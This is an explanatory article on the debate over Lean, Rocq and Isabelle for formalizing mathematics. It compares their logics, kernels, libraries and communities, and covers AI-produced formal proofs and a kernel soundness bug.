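# Lean, Rocq and Isabelle: the debate over which proof assistant mathematics and AI should use

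## What proof assistants are and what the dispute is about

A proof assistant is a computer program that checks a mathematical proof, written by a person or an AI system, against fixed logical rules. An ordinary proof skips the steps its author finds obvious, and a referee decides whether to believe them, but a proof assistant allows no such gaps. Formalization, the work of turning an ordinary proof into one that passes, was very slow until recently. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, estimates that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, a project he led, took about 20 years of human labour.

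Lean is the youngest of the well-known proof assistants and, according to Hales, the most popular among mathematicians. AI companies mostly use it too. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem, 13 million lines of Lean that its AI had produced in 11 days. The AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis that appeared in November was also in Lean (Breitner 2026, *Riemann con leche*). Rocq (called Coq until 2025) and Isabelle are decades older, and people had used both to check famous theorems before most mathematicians had heard of Lean. The dispute is about why Lean became more popular than either, and whether it deserved to.

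### One theorem, from statement to accepted proof

Take the fact that the square of an odd number is odd. Leonardo de Moura (2026), in *Lean*, a set of lecture slides by the system's creator, proves it in six lines. With the names changed, they read:

```
def IsOdd (m : Nat) : Prop := ∃ j, m = 2 * j + 1

theorem odd_squared : IsOdd m → IsOdd (m * m) := by
  intro ⟨c, h⟩
  simp [h, IsOdd]
  exists 2 * c * c + 2 * c
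  lia
```

The top line defines m as odd if m = 2j + 1 for some natural number j. The theorem statement follows. The four lines after `by` are tactics, commands that each change what remains to be proved. With `intro`, the user assumes that m is odd and names the number c and the equation m = 2c + 1 that this assumption provides. The `simp` line puts that equation into the goal, which now amounts to finding a j with (2c + 1)(2c + 1) = 2j + 1. Multiplying out by hand gives 4c² + 4c + 1, so the right j is 2c² + 2c, which the `exists` line supplies. The automatic procedure `lia` then proves the remaining arithmetic.

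These tactics are ordinary programs, some of them large, and they may contain mistakes. They don't need to be trustworthy because, as the Lean reference manual explains, each tactic produces a term in Lean's underlying logic, which the kernel then checks. The kernel is the small part of a proof assistant that one must trust, because it alone decides whether to accept a proof step. De Moura's slides also show a failed attempt to prove that 3 is odd. The attempt gives 2 as the number to be doubled, and the kernel rejects it because 2 × 2 + 1 is 5. A soundness bug is an error in a kernel that lets it accept a proof of a false statement.

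Even a perfect kernel cannot check that a formal statement means what its author intended. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician and one of the main voices in this debate, gives an example in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his Xena blog. He writes out what looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. Lean compiles this statement without an error, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0 and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. A sound kernel would reject any attempted proof of it, but a subtler mistake could easily produce a provable statement that is not the intended theorem. All proof assistants have this weakness, so it is not a reason to prefer one over another.

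### Three design choices

Every expression in these systems has a type, which fixes what sort of thing it is: a number, a list, a function from numbers to numbers. In dependent type theory, the logic of Lean and Rocq, a type may depend on a value. There is a type of lists of length 3, another of lists of length 4, and in general a type of lists of length n. In higher-order logic (HOL), the simpler logic of Isabelle/HOL and of a system named HOL Light, types cannot depend on values. There is one type for all lists of numbers, and a user who cares about length proves a separate theorem about it. (Isabelle can host other logics as well, but in this debate "Isabelle" nearly always means Isabelle/HOL.)

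Once types contain numbers, the checker has to work out when two types are the same. Lean and Rocq use definitional equality for this, which the type checker verifies by computation, without a proof from the user. In Lean, n + 0 computes to n by the definition of addition, but 0 + n = n needs a proof by induction. So a list of length n + 0 counts as a list of length n, but a list of length 0 + n does not until the user applies that proof. In Rocq's standard library, 0 + n computes to n and n + 0 = n needs the proof. Isabelle does not have this problem, and its creator, Lawrence Paulson, called this kind of equality "terrible" in *Questions on proof assistants* (2020).

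A separate choice is what counts as a proof. Classical logic is the ordinary logic of mathematics, in which every statement is true or false and the axiom of choice may be used. Constructive logic drops the law of excluded middle, so proving that something exists requires a way to produce it. The proof about odd squares works in both, since it gives the required number explicitly. A well-known proof that an irrational number raised to an irrational power can be rational works only in classical logic. Let x be √2 raised to the power √2. If x is rational, it is the example. If x is irrational, then x raised to the power √2 is the example, since it equals 2. A constructivist objects that the proof never establishes which of the two examples is right.

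Isabelle/HOL uses classical logic. The Rocq documentation describes Rocq's logic as a language for constructive mathematics, although users can add classical axioms. Lean has a type theory like Rocq's, but its users ordinarily reason classically, as Isabelle's do. The Lean manual lists an axiom of choice among Lean's three standard axioms.

Proof assistants also differ in what they keep once a proof has passed. Lean and Rocq store a proof object, a complete record of the proof that a second program can check. For the theorem above, it is the term that the four tactics built, and anyone who distrusts Lean's kernel can export it and run somebody else's checker on it. Isabelle and the HOL systems follow the LCF approach, in which the kernel checks each step as it happens and need not keep a full record. A theorem in these systems is a value of a protected data type, and only the kernel's inference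 rules can create such values. For example, one rule takes the theorems "A implies B" and "A" and returns the theorem "B". Paulson (2022), in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*, quotes a comparison with a lecturer at a small blackboard who rubs out the early parts of a proof to make room for the later ones. Discarding the steps saves a lot of memory, but, as Paulson acknowledges, a sceptic has to trust the kernel because the system produces no certificate to check elsewhere.

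### From Automath to Lean

| Begun or announced | System | Main originators | Logic | Stores full proofs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1968 | Automath | N. G. de Bruijn | Early dependent types | Yes |
| 1975 | Edinburgh LCF | Robin Milner | Logic for Computable Functions | No |
| 1984 | Coq, now Rocq | Thierry Coquand, Gérard Huet | Dependent type theory | Yes |
| 1986 | Isabelle | Lawrence Paulson, later with Tobias Nipkow | Mostly HOL | Not required |
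| Mid-1990s | HOL Light | John Harrison | HOL | Not required |
| 2013 | Lean | Leonardo de Moura | Dependent type theory | Yes |

People had formalized substantial mathematics before most of these systems existed. By 1977 L. S. Jutting had used Automath to formalize a whole textbook, Landau's *Foundations of Analysis*, which builds the complex numbers from pure logic. Paulson says in *Why not just use Lean?* that nobody matched this for 20 years, though he concedes that Automath's notation was horrible and that it had no automation.

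The LCF line moved instead towards checking hardware and software. *50 years of proof assistants* (Paulson, 2025) identifies the turning point as the Pentium chip's division error of 1994, which cost Intel nearly half a billion dollars. Harrison, then a doctoral student at Cambridge, set out to verify floating-point arithmetic, for which he needed the real numbers and a good deal of analysis. Paulson first planned Isabelle as a tool for constructive type theory, but the HOL version that became dominant arrived only in 1991.

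That same year Christine Paulin extended Coq's logic to the calculus of inductive constructions, which is essentially the formalism that Rocq and Lean both use today. The two systems are similar enough that in 2020 Freek Wiedijk, who has spent years comparing proof assistants, called Lean "a Coq clone by Microsoft". De Moura had started Lean at Microsoft Research in 2013, and the Lean manual dates the first official release to June 2014. Coq later changed its name, after a long argument among its users over how the old one sounds in English. The release of Rocq 9.0 on 12 March 2025 completed the change. The new name honours Rocquencourt, the research site outside Paris where the system began.

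Three formal proofs stand out from the years before Lean became important. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a proof in Coq of the four colour theorem, that four colours suffice for any map. The 1977 proof had relied on ad hoc computer code that many people distrusted, and Gonthier's version ended those doubts. The 1963 proof of the odd order theorem, that every finite group with an odd number of elements is solvable, took 255 journal pages. The Coq version was finished in September 2012 and, according to a lecture on the Lean website, has about 150,000 lines, with 13,000 lemmas and theorems. Hales announced a formal proof of the Kepler conjecture in August 2014. His team did most of it in HOL Light and one part, a classification of certain graphs, in Isabelle.

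Isabelle users had also formalized the prime number theorem and Gödel's second incompleteness theorem by then. Paulson remembers that few mathematicians were impressed. The proofs were long and intricate, but they did not use the elaborate structures of modern research, such as the schemes and perfectoid spaces of algebraic geometry.

### The main participants

Buzzard did the most to change that, as Paulson himself says. He is a number theorist and professor of pure mathematics at Imperial College London (Lipton 2020, *The Future of Mathematics?*). By Paulson's account, he took up Lean for his teaching after hearing that Hales, whose own major proof is in HOL Light and Isabelle, planned to build a library of modern definitions in Lean. Buzzard's essay *What is the point of computers?* (2021) urges mathematicians to learn a proof assistant and put their own fields into it, because computer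 scientists lack the knowledge to do it for them. He has years of campaigning at stake, and a community of mathematicians who followed his lead. He is still cautious about claims made for formal proofs. When Anthropic asked him to look at its Fermat proof, he declined to make any claims about it until he could see the code compile, which required a borrowed machine with 500 gigabytes of memory.

Paulson, of the University of Cambridge, has worked on proof assistants since 1982. He writes his blog partly to give people reasons to consider Isabelle, and he writes with some irritation that anyone who formalizes mathematics today must explain why they are not using Lean. He is defending both Isabelle and a research tradition whose results he thinks newcomers overlook. He also has a practical interest, since he has worked with Amazon Web Services (AWS) on a security component for its cloud servers,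 verified with 260,000 lines of Isabelle. He admits to being biased when he praises that project.

De Moura signed *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) as a Distinguished Scientist at AWS and as chief architect of the Lean Focused Research Organization (FRO), the nonprofit he and Sebastian Ullrich founded in 2023 to develop Lean. The FRO depends on philanthropy. *From Trust to Verification* (Simons Foundation, 2026) reports a $5 million gift from the foundation's international arm and quotes de Moura as saying that Lean would be impossible to run without such money. The FRO is planned to last five years, after which a permanent foundation should take over. So de Moura needs Lean to keep its users and donors, and its kernel to keep its reputation, since AI companies worth more than a billion dollars each now build on it.

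### The claims at issue

The debate involves four claims. People who defend Lean often make several of them at once, but they are worth considering separately because different evidence applies to each.

One explanation for Lean's lead is that its logic suits modern mathematics better. Dependent types seem well suited to structures like schemes. Paulson says that as late as 2017 he would have been cautious about how much of this mathematics Isabelle could handle, though he has since become much more confident. But dependent types alone cannot explain why Lean overtook Rocq, which also has them.

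Another explanation for Lean's lead in users is its library and community. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) says his main reason for using Lean is Mathlib, the single shared library in which its users collect their mathematics. On this view, the logic hardly matters, and Isabelle or Rocq might have taken the lead with the same community. Formalized results are more evenly spread across the systems than users are. Freek Wiedijk's *Formalizing 100 Theorems* tracks a standard list of 100 theorems and credits HOL Light and Isabelle with 95 each, Lean with 83 and Rocq with 80.

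De Moura pointed out in April 2026 that every AI system to have solved International Mathematical Olympiad problems with formal proofs had used Lean. This is good evidence that AI developers choose Lean, but much weaker evidence that AI works better in it, because developers may choose Lean for its library and the available training data. Testing whether AI works better in Lean requires running comparable models on comparable problems in more than one system.

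The last claim is that Lean's checker deserves more trust because its kernel is small and independent programs can recheck its proof objects. In July 2026, however, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem, and both Lean's kernel and an outside checker accepted it. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) traces the failure to two unrelated programming errors, one in each checker, and maintains that independent checking still works provided both programs are up to date. *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Paulson, 2026) blames how much machinery systems like Lean put in the kernel, and recommends HOL Light or its relative HOL4 for anyone concerned mainly with soundness.

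## Arguments from logic: dependent types and classical reasoning

The argument over whether Lean's logic suits modern mathematics better became public in early 2020. On 9 February, Buzzard published a blog post, *Where is the fashionable mathematics?*, asking the users of every proof assistant what they were doing to attract mathematicians. In the passage on Isabelle, which Ken K. (2020) forwarded to a mailing list for HOL users, he pointed out that HOL has no dependent types and asked whether whole areas of mathematics are therefore off limits to it. He conjectured that they are and challenged readers to prove him wrong.

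Three weeks later Jason Gross, who was writing a thesis on performance problems in Coq, asked several mailing lists why anyone bases a proof assistant on dependent types. The only reasons he could think of were "it's fun" and "lots of people do it". In *Why dependent type theory?*, Morrison (2020) relayed Buzzard's challenge and added that mathematicians already understand dependent types very well in practice, though they officially know nothing about type theory. Buzzard then joined the thread.

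### Why a sheaf looks like a dependent type

Buzzard's main example is the sheaf, a basic concept of algebraic geometry. A sheaf of rings on a space assigns a ring F(U) to every open set U, along with a restriction map from F(U) to F(V) whenever V lies inside U. For instance, F(U) could be the ring of continuous real-valued functions on U. In Lean, F is a function that takes an open set and returns a type with a ring structure. HOL doesn't allow such a function, because its types cannot depend on values such as U.

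In *locally ringed spaces in Isabelle* (Buzzard and Carneiro, 2019), a thread in the Lean chat, Sébastien Gouëzel, who has used both systems, explains the usual workaround. The user picks one big type that holds the elements of all the rings and makes each F(U) a subset of it, since a subset may depend on U. But much of Isabelle's material on rings uses type classes, which attach operations and laws to a whole type. A subset is not a type, so those theorems don't apply to F(U), and somebody has to develop the theory of rings again for subsets.

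In his February post, Buzzard doubted that Isabelle users could define the Picard group of a scheme, which appears throughout the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and requires tensor products of sheaves of modules. Morrison pointed out that no proof assistant, including Lean, had it at the time. Buzzard (2020) made a milder claim in Gross's thread on 13 March. He accepted that much 19th- and early 20th-century mathematics does not need dependent types, as Isabelle and HOL Light had shown, but suspected that master's-level algebraic geometry and homological algebra would be "too inconvenient" without them. He also asked for data, in the form of libraries covering the normal undergraduate curriculum in every system.

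These claims need different tests, because a single counterexample refutes a claim of impossibility, while inconvenience is a matter of degree. Paulson agreed at least that data was needed. In July 2020 he joined an exchange between Kubota and Eberl on the Isabelle mailing list and called the role of dependent types one of the field's key scientific questions, which he said only experience could answer.

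### Dimensions and field extensions

HOL Light users had already met a simpler form of the problem. The space ℝⁿ depends on the number n, but HOL types cannot depend on values. Paulson (2018), in *Formalising Mathematics In Simple Type Theory*, describes Harrison's solution of representing the dimension by a type with that many elements. A point of ℝ³, for example, is a function from a three-element type to the real numbers, which gives the point's three coordinates. Because the dimension is a type variable, one theorem covers every dimension, and the type checker rejects the dot product of two vectors of different dimensions.

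Paulson admits that this encoding gets ugly when users do arithmetic on dimensions. They also have to write ℝ as ℝ¹ to apply the topological results to the real line. But HOL Light's library used the encoding for the Cauchy integral theorem, the Riemann mapping theorem and the Jordan curve theorem, so it works for a good deal of serious analysis.

In *Why don't you use dependent types?* (Paulson, 2025), Paulson recalls that field extensions worried him more, particularly F[a], the field F enlarged by a root a of some polynomial. Each enlargement looks like a new type that depends on the polynomial, and the proof that every field has an algebraically closed extension involves an infinite series of such enlargements. Paulo Emílio de Vilhena and Martin Baillon nevertheless proved this theorem in Isabelle/HOL as part of Paulson's ALEXANDRIA project. Paulson says nobody had proved it in a proof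 assistant before.

### How the schemes were built

Buzzard had specifically asked for schemes. Laurent Chicli had formalized affine schemes, the simplest kind, in Coq in 2003, but his code fell out of date long ago. A group led by Buzzard had defined schemes in Lean in 2019. *Simple Type Theory is not too Simple* (Bordg, Paulson and Li, 2021) defines them in Isabelle/HOL and proves that an affine scheme is a scheme, the theorem that the Lean group had used as its benchmark. The Isabelle development takes 7,300 lines, including the topology and commutative algebra it needed.

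They did it with locales, Isabelle's module system. A locale is a named list of parameters and assumptions. The locale for monoids, for example, has a set, an operation and a unit element as parameters, and the monoid laws as assumptions. Logically, this is only a predicate on such triples, so it requires no new types. One locale can extend another or contain several copies of it. The locale for ring homomorphisms contains two copies of the ring locale, one for the source and one for the target.

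In the locale for presheaves (sheaves without the gluing conditions), F takes a set of points U and returns a set F(U), whose elements have the same type for every U. Addition and multiplication take U as an extra argument, and the locale's assumptions guarantee that F(U) is a ring whenever U is open. The types therefore stay fixed while the sets and assumptions depend on U.

HOL can handle even the step that seems most in need of dependent types, which is defining the sheaf attached to a commutative ring R. The sheaf's underlying space, the spectrum of R, consists of the prime ideals of R. The textbook definition uses functions s that send each prime ideal p to an element of the local ring at p, so the values of s lie in different rings. But the elements of each local ring are fractions, and a fraction is an equivalence class of pairs of elements of R, so it has the same HOL type for every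 p, namely a set of pairs. So s can be an ordinary function whose values are sets of pairs, with the added condition that s(p) belongs to the local ring at p.

The workaround is not quite complete. By definition, every point of a scheme has a neighbourhood that looks like the spectrum of some ring, but HOL cannot express "some ring" where the ring may be of any type. Bordg and colleagues had to add a dummy parameter just to fix the type of these rings. In *Poor man's dependent types for Isabelle/HOL*, Unruh lists other statements with this difficulty, such as the existence of a field of size p for every prime p, and says that the lack of dependent types sometimes leads to dead ends. Manuel Eberl, an Isabelle user who had written his own quick definition of schemes in reply to Buzzard, told Kubota that he had never seen the restriction cause trouble in practice.

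### What the schemes settled

Buzzard accepts that the claim of impossibility was wrong. In a 2024 discussion, *is dependent type theory a must to define a sheaf?* (Cha, Buzzard and Loreaux), he wrote that Paulson had "succeeded" and that he hadn't wanted to keep arguing because it would look like sour grapes. But he noted that Isabelle's existing typeclass theorems about rings do not apply to the rings in this sheaf, and that nobody had developed algebraic geometry in Isabelle any further. He thought the definition might be correct but unusable, whereas Lean's users had shown that theirs was usable by building on it.

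Buzzard also posed a new challenge about two constructions, one that turns a commutative ring into a scheme (its spectrum) and one that turns a scheme back into a ring (its global sections). A standard theorem relates the two as adjoint functors. He asked how an Isabelle user would even state this theorem, given that the Archive of Formal Proofs (AFP), Isabelle's refereed collection of separate developments, contained four different definitions of a category. Nobody in the discussion tried to state it in Isabelle.

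Chelsea Edmonds, answering for Isabelle, suspected that the work had no sequel because so few Isabelle users do algebraic geometry. Eberl had given the same reason in 2020 for Isabelle's lack of schemes, adding that he barely knew what they were. Edmonds was also confident that the two treatments of rings would be fairly easy to connect. The lack of a sequel is weak evidence here, because either an awkward definition or a shortage of interested people could explain it.

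Isabelle users themselves provide better evidence of awkwardness. Bordg and colleagues call their own development unnecessarily verbose in places because locales offer no convenient way to bundle arguments. In their lemma on composing two maps of presheaves, they have to list seven separate items for each of the three presheaves. They consider this a fixable engineering problem. Chekhov (2021), commenting on the paper on the Isabelle mailing list, was less hopeful. He had tried a very similar design and found that the parameter lists quickly became unwieldy and that the design made it hard to reason about how different structures relate, which is the purpose of category theory.

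Paulson complains that people stopped saying that mathematics needs dependent types and started saying that dependent types give nicer proofs, without ever proving it. The complaint about the missing proof is fair, but his account of a shift is less fair to Buzzard, who had already put his claim in terms of convenience a year before the schemes paper appeared.

### How strong the logics are

Another concern is that HOL may be too weak to prove some modern theorems. It is much weaker than ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which is the usual basis for comparison. Roughly, HOL provides the natural numbers, all sets of natural numbers, all sets of those sets, and so on for any finite number of steps, while ZFC continues far beyond that.

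Lean's logic is stronger than ZFC. It is equiconsistent with ZFC plus infinitely many inaccessible cardinals (sizes so large that ZFC cannot prove they exist), so a contradiction in either system would imply one in the other. Rocq's logic with a version of the axiom of choice has the same strength. Bresolin and Mamino (2026), in *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, prove the stronger result that a statement about natural numbers and sets of natural numbers has a proof in Lean exactly when it has one in this extended set theory.

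These differences rarely matter, because most mathematics uses very little of the available strength. Paulson says that even elaborate layers of definitions, including those for schemes, do not reach far up the hierarchy of sets. He recalls only a couple of proofs that required his team to add the ZF axioms to HOL, and the statements of those theorems mentioned objects of ZF set theory. Chekhov still considers the limits severe, because published mathematics commonly assumes ZFC or a stronger theory and plain HOL cannot construct some large categories. Eugene Stark, who has formalized category theory in Isabelle, replied that many applications need only small categories.

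### The cost of putting values into types

Paulson himself criticizes dependent types for the difficulties they cause, and his standard example resembles the earlier one of lists of length n + 0 and 0 + n. If n is a variable and T(n) is the type of lists of length n, Lean's checker treats T(n + 1) and T(1 + n) as different types, even though Lean's library contains a proof that n + 1 = 1 + n. This happens because n + 1 computes to the successor of n, but 1 + n does not compute to anything simpler. Particular numbers cause no difficulty, since T(5 + 1) and T(1 + 5) both compute to T(6).

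A user who has a list of type T(n + 1) and needs one of type T(1 + n) must use that proof to convert the list. This conversion, called a cast, stays in the expression, and later proofs need lemmas showing that a cast leaves the entries unchanged. The problem can also arise in stating a theorem. Joining lists is associative, so (u ++ v) ++ w is the same list as u ++ (v ++ w). If the lists have lengths a, b and c, the two sides have types T((a + b) + c) and T(a + (b + c)), and Lean rejects the equation before anyone can try to prove it. In Isabelle, where all these lists have the same type, the equation is an ordinary lemma.

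A type checker that accepted any two types whose lengths are provably equal would have to decide arbitrary equations, which no program can do. Rothgang, Rabe and Benzmüller explain in *Theorem Proving in Dependently-Typed Higher-Order Logic* (2023) that most dependently typed systems therefore give the checker only a weaker, decidable equality. Paulson adds that even this restricted check is a heavy computation. Gross's thesis supports this for Coq, attributing a large class of slowdowns to the use or misuse of dependent types.

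Buzzard conceded in the 2020 thread that equality between types is an issue in Lean, but given how quickly the library was growing, he didn't see why it should matter to mathematicians in practice. But it had caused problems in his own schemes project. His group's textbook source treats R[1/f][1/g], formed by inverting f and then g, as equal to R[1/fg], formed by inverting both at once. These are different constructions in Lean, and the group could not prove them equal. Mathlib now avoids the question by proving such results for any ring that has the defining property of R[1/fg]. The group also needed a map from the ring of ι(U) to the ring of U, where ι is the identity map and so ι(U) = U. Reid Barton solved this by using the restriction map instead of insisting that the two rings were the same. Bordg and colleagues had neither problem, partly because they started from a different textbook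 definition.

Experienced users of dependent types learn to avoid many of these problems. Paulson says that both Mathlib and Mathematical Components (MathComp), the largest mathematical library for Rocq, discourage dependent types, and that quite a few people have told him the secret is knowing when not to use them. In Mathlib, for example, a subgroup of G is a subset of G with certain properties, much as it would be in Isabelle, so users can intersect two subgroups without casts. This is a concession to Paulson's side, but Mathlib's users, unlike Isabelle's, can still use a dependent type when they want one, as they do for sheaves.

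Paulson also argues that simpler logics are easier to automate, and Edmonds has heard the same from people who work on automation. Isabelle's automation is very good, though it is hard to tell how much of that comes from the logic and how much from decades of engineering. Eberl wrote that he would seriously consider switching to a system that combined dependent types with Isabelle's automation, structured proofs and scalability.

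### Dividing by zero

Lean's users could rely on dependent types for division, but mostly don't. In a system with dependent types, division can take three arguments: x, y, and a proof that y is not zero. De Bruijn had this idea for Automath, and *Adventures in Formalization 4* (Mulligan 2015) reports that Agda, a constructive proof assistant, works this way, although Agda tries to find the proof itself. De Bruijn soon noticed that the value of x/y might then depend on which proof of y ≠ 0 was given, which would be absurd. To prevent this, he needed proof irrelevance, a rule that all proofs of the same statement count as equal.

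Isabelle and Mathlib both take a cruder approach and set x/0 = 0. *Undefined values, or what do we get when we divide by zero?* (Paulson, 2021) explains that many laws then hold without any side condition. For example, (x + y)/z = x/z + y/z holds even when z is 0, because it becomes 0 = 0 + 0. Other laws, such as x/x = 1, still need the divisor to be nonzero. No contradiction can arise, because the convention defines a function that agrees with ordinary division whenever the divisor is nonzero.

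Loreaux and Marion (2025) suggest that anyone who prefers the three-argument version of division try using it to write 1/((2/3) + (4/5)). This requires proofs that 3, 5 and the sum 2/3 + 4/5 are not zero before one can even write the number down. Default values help in harder cases too. Doll, Gouezel and colleagues (2023) discuss the change-of-variables formula for integrals, which Mathlib states without assuming that the function is integrable, because both sides are 0 when it is not. Rocq's standard library took the stricter approach to derivatives and integrals, which the developers of Coquelicot, a later analysis library for Rocq, found especially cumbersome.

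The disadvantage is that a reader may think a formula about an integral implies that the integral exists. Loreaux accepts this risk and points out that such a misreading never makes a proof invalid.

To define x/y as 0 when y = 0 and as the usual quotient otherwise, one must also assume that every real number either is zero or isn't. This is an instance of the law of excluded middle, so a constructivist cannot use the definition for real numbers.

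### Lean's axioms and Rocq's setoids

Mathlib's users routinely assume excluded middle, and Buzzard insists that no working mathematician would take seriously a system that lacked it. In Lean, excluded middle is a theorem, proved from the three standard axioms by an argument due to Radu Diaconescu. Those axioms are propositional extensionality, which makes two statements equal if each implies the other; choice, which produces an element of any type that has one; and an axiom about quotients.

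The axiom of choice implies that every statement P is either true or false. Let A be the set that contains 0, and also 1 if P is true. Let B be the set that contains 1, and also 0 if P is true. Neither set is empty, so choice gives an element a of A and an element b of B. If a is 1 or b is 0, then P is true. Otherwise a is 0 and b is 1, and P is false, because if P were true, A and B would be the same set and choice would give the same element for both. Getting the same element also requires proof irrelevance, which Lean has built in, since otherwise the chosen element might depend on how one proved the set nonempty.

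The quotient axiom supports a very common construction, treating equivalent objects as equal. For example, a fraction is a pair of integers, with (1, 2) and (2, 4) counting as the same. Lean's users form the quotient type of these pairs, and the axiom makes the classes of (1, 2) and (2, 4) equal, so either class can replace the other anywhere. To define a function on fractions, the user proves once that it gives equal results for equivalent pairs.

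Rocq does not have quotient types of this kind. The traditional substitute is a setoid, which is a type together with an equivalence relation. The pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) remain different but equivalent objects. To replace one with the other inside a larger expression, the user needs a proof that every function around it respects the relation. Rocq has tools for this, but its users still talk of "setoid hell". Paulson remarks that Jutting dealt with equivalence classes in Automath in the 1970s with no such complaints.

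### Did constructivism leave mathematics to Lean?

Paulson thinks that habits like these, and a "curious obsession" with constructive proofs in particular, hindered Rocq's use in mathematics, "leaving the field to Lean". One of his examples is the odd order theorem, whose proof the Coq team announced as constructive. Buzzard's response to that feature was "And we don't care." Paulson doubts that the word "constructive" means much here, because a constructive proof should supply evidence that a given group is solvable, and a computer can simply check this for a finite group.

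MathComp, which grew out of that project, works mostly with objects for which a computer can decide every relevant question, so excluded middle holds for them without an axiom. Paulson calls its representation of finite sets as lists of true and false values "ingenious but horrifying". This restriction to decidable objects works for finite groups, but in constructive analysis one cannot assume that a real number is negative, zero or positive, and x ≠ 0 does not guarantee that x has an inverse.

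Rocq allows classical mathematics. Coquelicot assumes some classical principles about the real numbers. MathComp's analysis library assumes propositional extensionality, functional extensionality and a form of choice, which together yield excluded middle, much as in Lean. Automath also had dependent types, and people used it mainly for classical mathematics. Rocq's constructive tradition therefore comes from its culture and from how people wrote its older libraries, so Paulson's charge is best read as a claim about Rocq's community.

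Logic is a plausible but incomplete explanation for Lean's success. A mathematician who tried Rocq had to find out which libraries were classical and whether they were compatible, but rarely had to consider this in Lean. Wiedijk made a similar point in 2020, when he listed function extensionality, proof irrelevance and quotient types among the things Lean provides without difficulty. But Isabelle/HOL did not win over mathematicians either, although it had been classical from the start. If logic explains Lean's success at all, it must be through the combination of dependent types and classical reasoning, which only Lean among the three systems offered by default. The effect of this combination is hard to separate from that of Mathlib, because Mathlib's users adopted the logic and the library together.

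## The record of libraries and users, and the break between Lean 3 and Lean 4

Lean had very few users in its first four years. Hales names Jeremy Avigad of Carnegie Mellon University as the first, and attended a seminar on Lean that Avigad ran in 2015. According to the Simons Foundation, only de Moura and Sebastian Ullrich added code to the system for several years after that. In 2017 Mario Carneiro, a graduate student of Avigad's, and Johannes Hölzl took parts of Lean's core library to start a separate mathematical library, Mathlib.

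In *mathematicians' favorite proof assistant?*, Cha (2023) asked the Lean chat whether Lean now had more working mathematicians than any other system, and several early users replied with their recollections. In the summer of 2017, Buzzard, Morrison and Patrick Massot were asking questions in a chat room, and Carneiro, Hölzl and Simon Hudon were answering them. Buzzard knew no type theory and could find almost nothing readable about it, so he relied on Carneiro's answers. Hales gave a talk that year presenting a plan for a library of definitions in Lean. The plan impressed Buzzard because Hales had seen many proof assistants and cared about the mathematics that departments actually do.

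Buzzard then brought others to Lean. One user in the thread blames him and the Natural Number Game, in which players prove facts of arithmetic in Lean. The game is still in use, and Taylor's course at ETH Zürich began with it in 2025. Taylor says about ten hours of classes were enough for him to check later that AI had formalized his papers correctly.

The project that made Lean famous started on Buzzard's blog. In 2019 Peter Scholze wrote a proof of a theorem he needed for a new theory, but the proof was so complicated that he struggled to tell whether it was correct. On 5 December 2020 he proposed a formal check, which he called the Liquid Tensor Experiment (Lee 2026, *(auto)formalization, but why*). Within several months, a team led by Johan Commelin and Adam Topaz confirmed the argument that worried him, and they finished the whole project on 14 July 2022. They also found a cleaner proof,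 according to Quanta Magazine's *In Math, Rigor Is Vital* (2026).

Earlier formal proofs had mostly confirmed theorems that mathematicians already believed, but in this case a leading mathematician wanted to know whether the result was correct. Lean's users soon got faster at this kind of work. Rothgang's *Growing mathlib* lists Terence Tao's 2023 project on the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture, which took three weeks and was finished before the paper went to a journal. These projects show that Lean can handle current research, but they are not evidence that Rocq or Isabelle would have failed, because the volunteers already used Lean.

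### A sociological matter?

In his answer to Cha, Buzzard agreed that Lean had the most mathematicians but thought this might be "just a sociological issue" and not the result of mathematicians comparing the systems and choosing the best. He thought Lean's advantage was that it had "no history". Other systems had already attracted constructivists and computer scientists with interests of their own, while Carneiro and Hölzl were happy to let mathematicians have the classical library they wanted.

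Carneiro wrote that nobody had predicted Lean's success with mathematicians, and that Avigad had doubted whether Mathlib could succeed as a completely open project. Carneiro preferred Lean's interface to Coq's, but he did not consider the technical differences massive and thought the cultural difference was much bigger. Other people in the thread mentioned the tutorials, the documentation and how much Lean code looks like a textbook. One of them, Mac Malone, prefers constructive logic and disliked Lean's emphasis on classical reasoning, but chose Lean anyway because the older systems' syntax and editors put him off.

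Everyone in this thread was posting in Lean's own chat, so they are a poor sample of people who have tried several systems. But Buzzard and Carneiro's testimony is more convincing because they had every reason to credit Lean's design and mostly credited other things. Lean's lead was also narrow. Commelin pointed out that in 2023 Coq and Isabelle still had more users overall, mainly computer scientists, and that almost no professional mathematicians used any proof assistant. Henrik Böving saw little reason for a computer scientist who verifies algorithms in Isabelle to switch, given Isabelle's automation.

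Charles Hoskinson gave Carnegie Mellon $20 million for a centre focused on Lean in 2021, and Alex Gerko gave $10 million in July 2025, half to Mathlib and half to the Lean FRO. These large donations came too late to explain why mathematicians started using Lean in 2017, though the money probably helps to keep them using it.

### What the library counts measure

| Library | Date of figures | Lines of code | Theorems and lemmas |
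|---|---|---|---|
| Mathlib (Lean) | October 2026 | 2.5 million | nearly 300,000 |
| Archive of Formal Proofs (Isabelle) | August 2026 | 5.4 million | about 325,400 |
| Mathematical Components (Rocq) | August 2025 | 150,000 | – |

The Mathlib figures come from Hales, and the Archive of Formal Proofs (AFP) figures come from its *Statistics* page. The MathComp figure comes from *Growing Mathlib* (Baanen, Ballard and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Mathlib maintainers.

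The AFP has more than twice as many lines as Mathlib, but Baanen and colleagues note that about half of the AFP's articles verify particular algorithms. If those articles are of average length, the rest come to about 2.7 million lines, close to Mathlib's size. The MathComp figure understates what exists in Rocq, because it leaves out the proofs of the four colour and odd order theorems and the thousands of packages in Rocq's archive. Counting theorems is not much better than counting lines, since a trivial lemma and a famous theorem each count as one.

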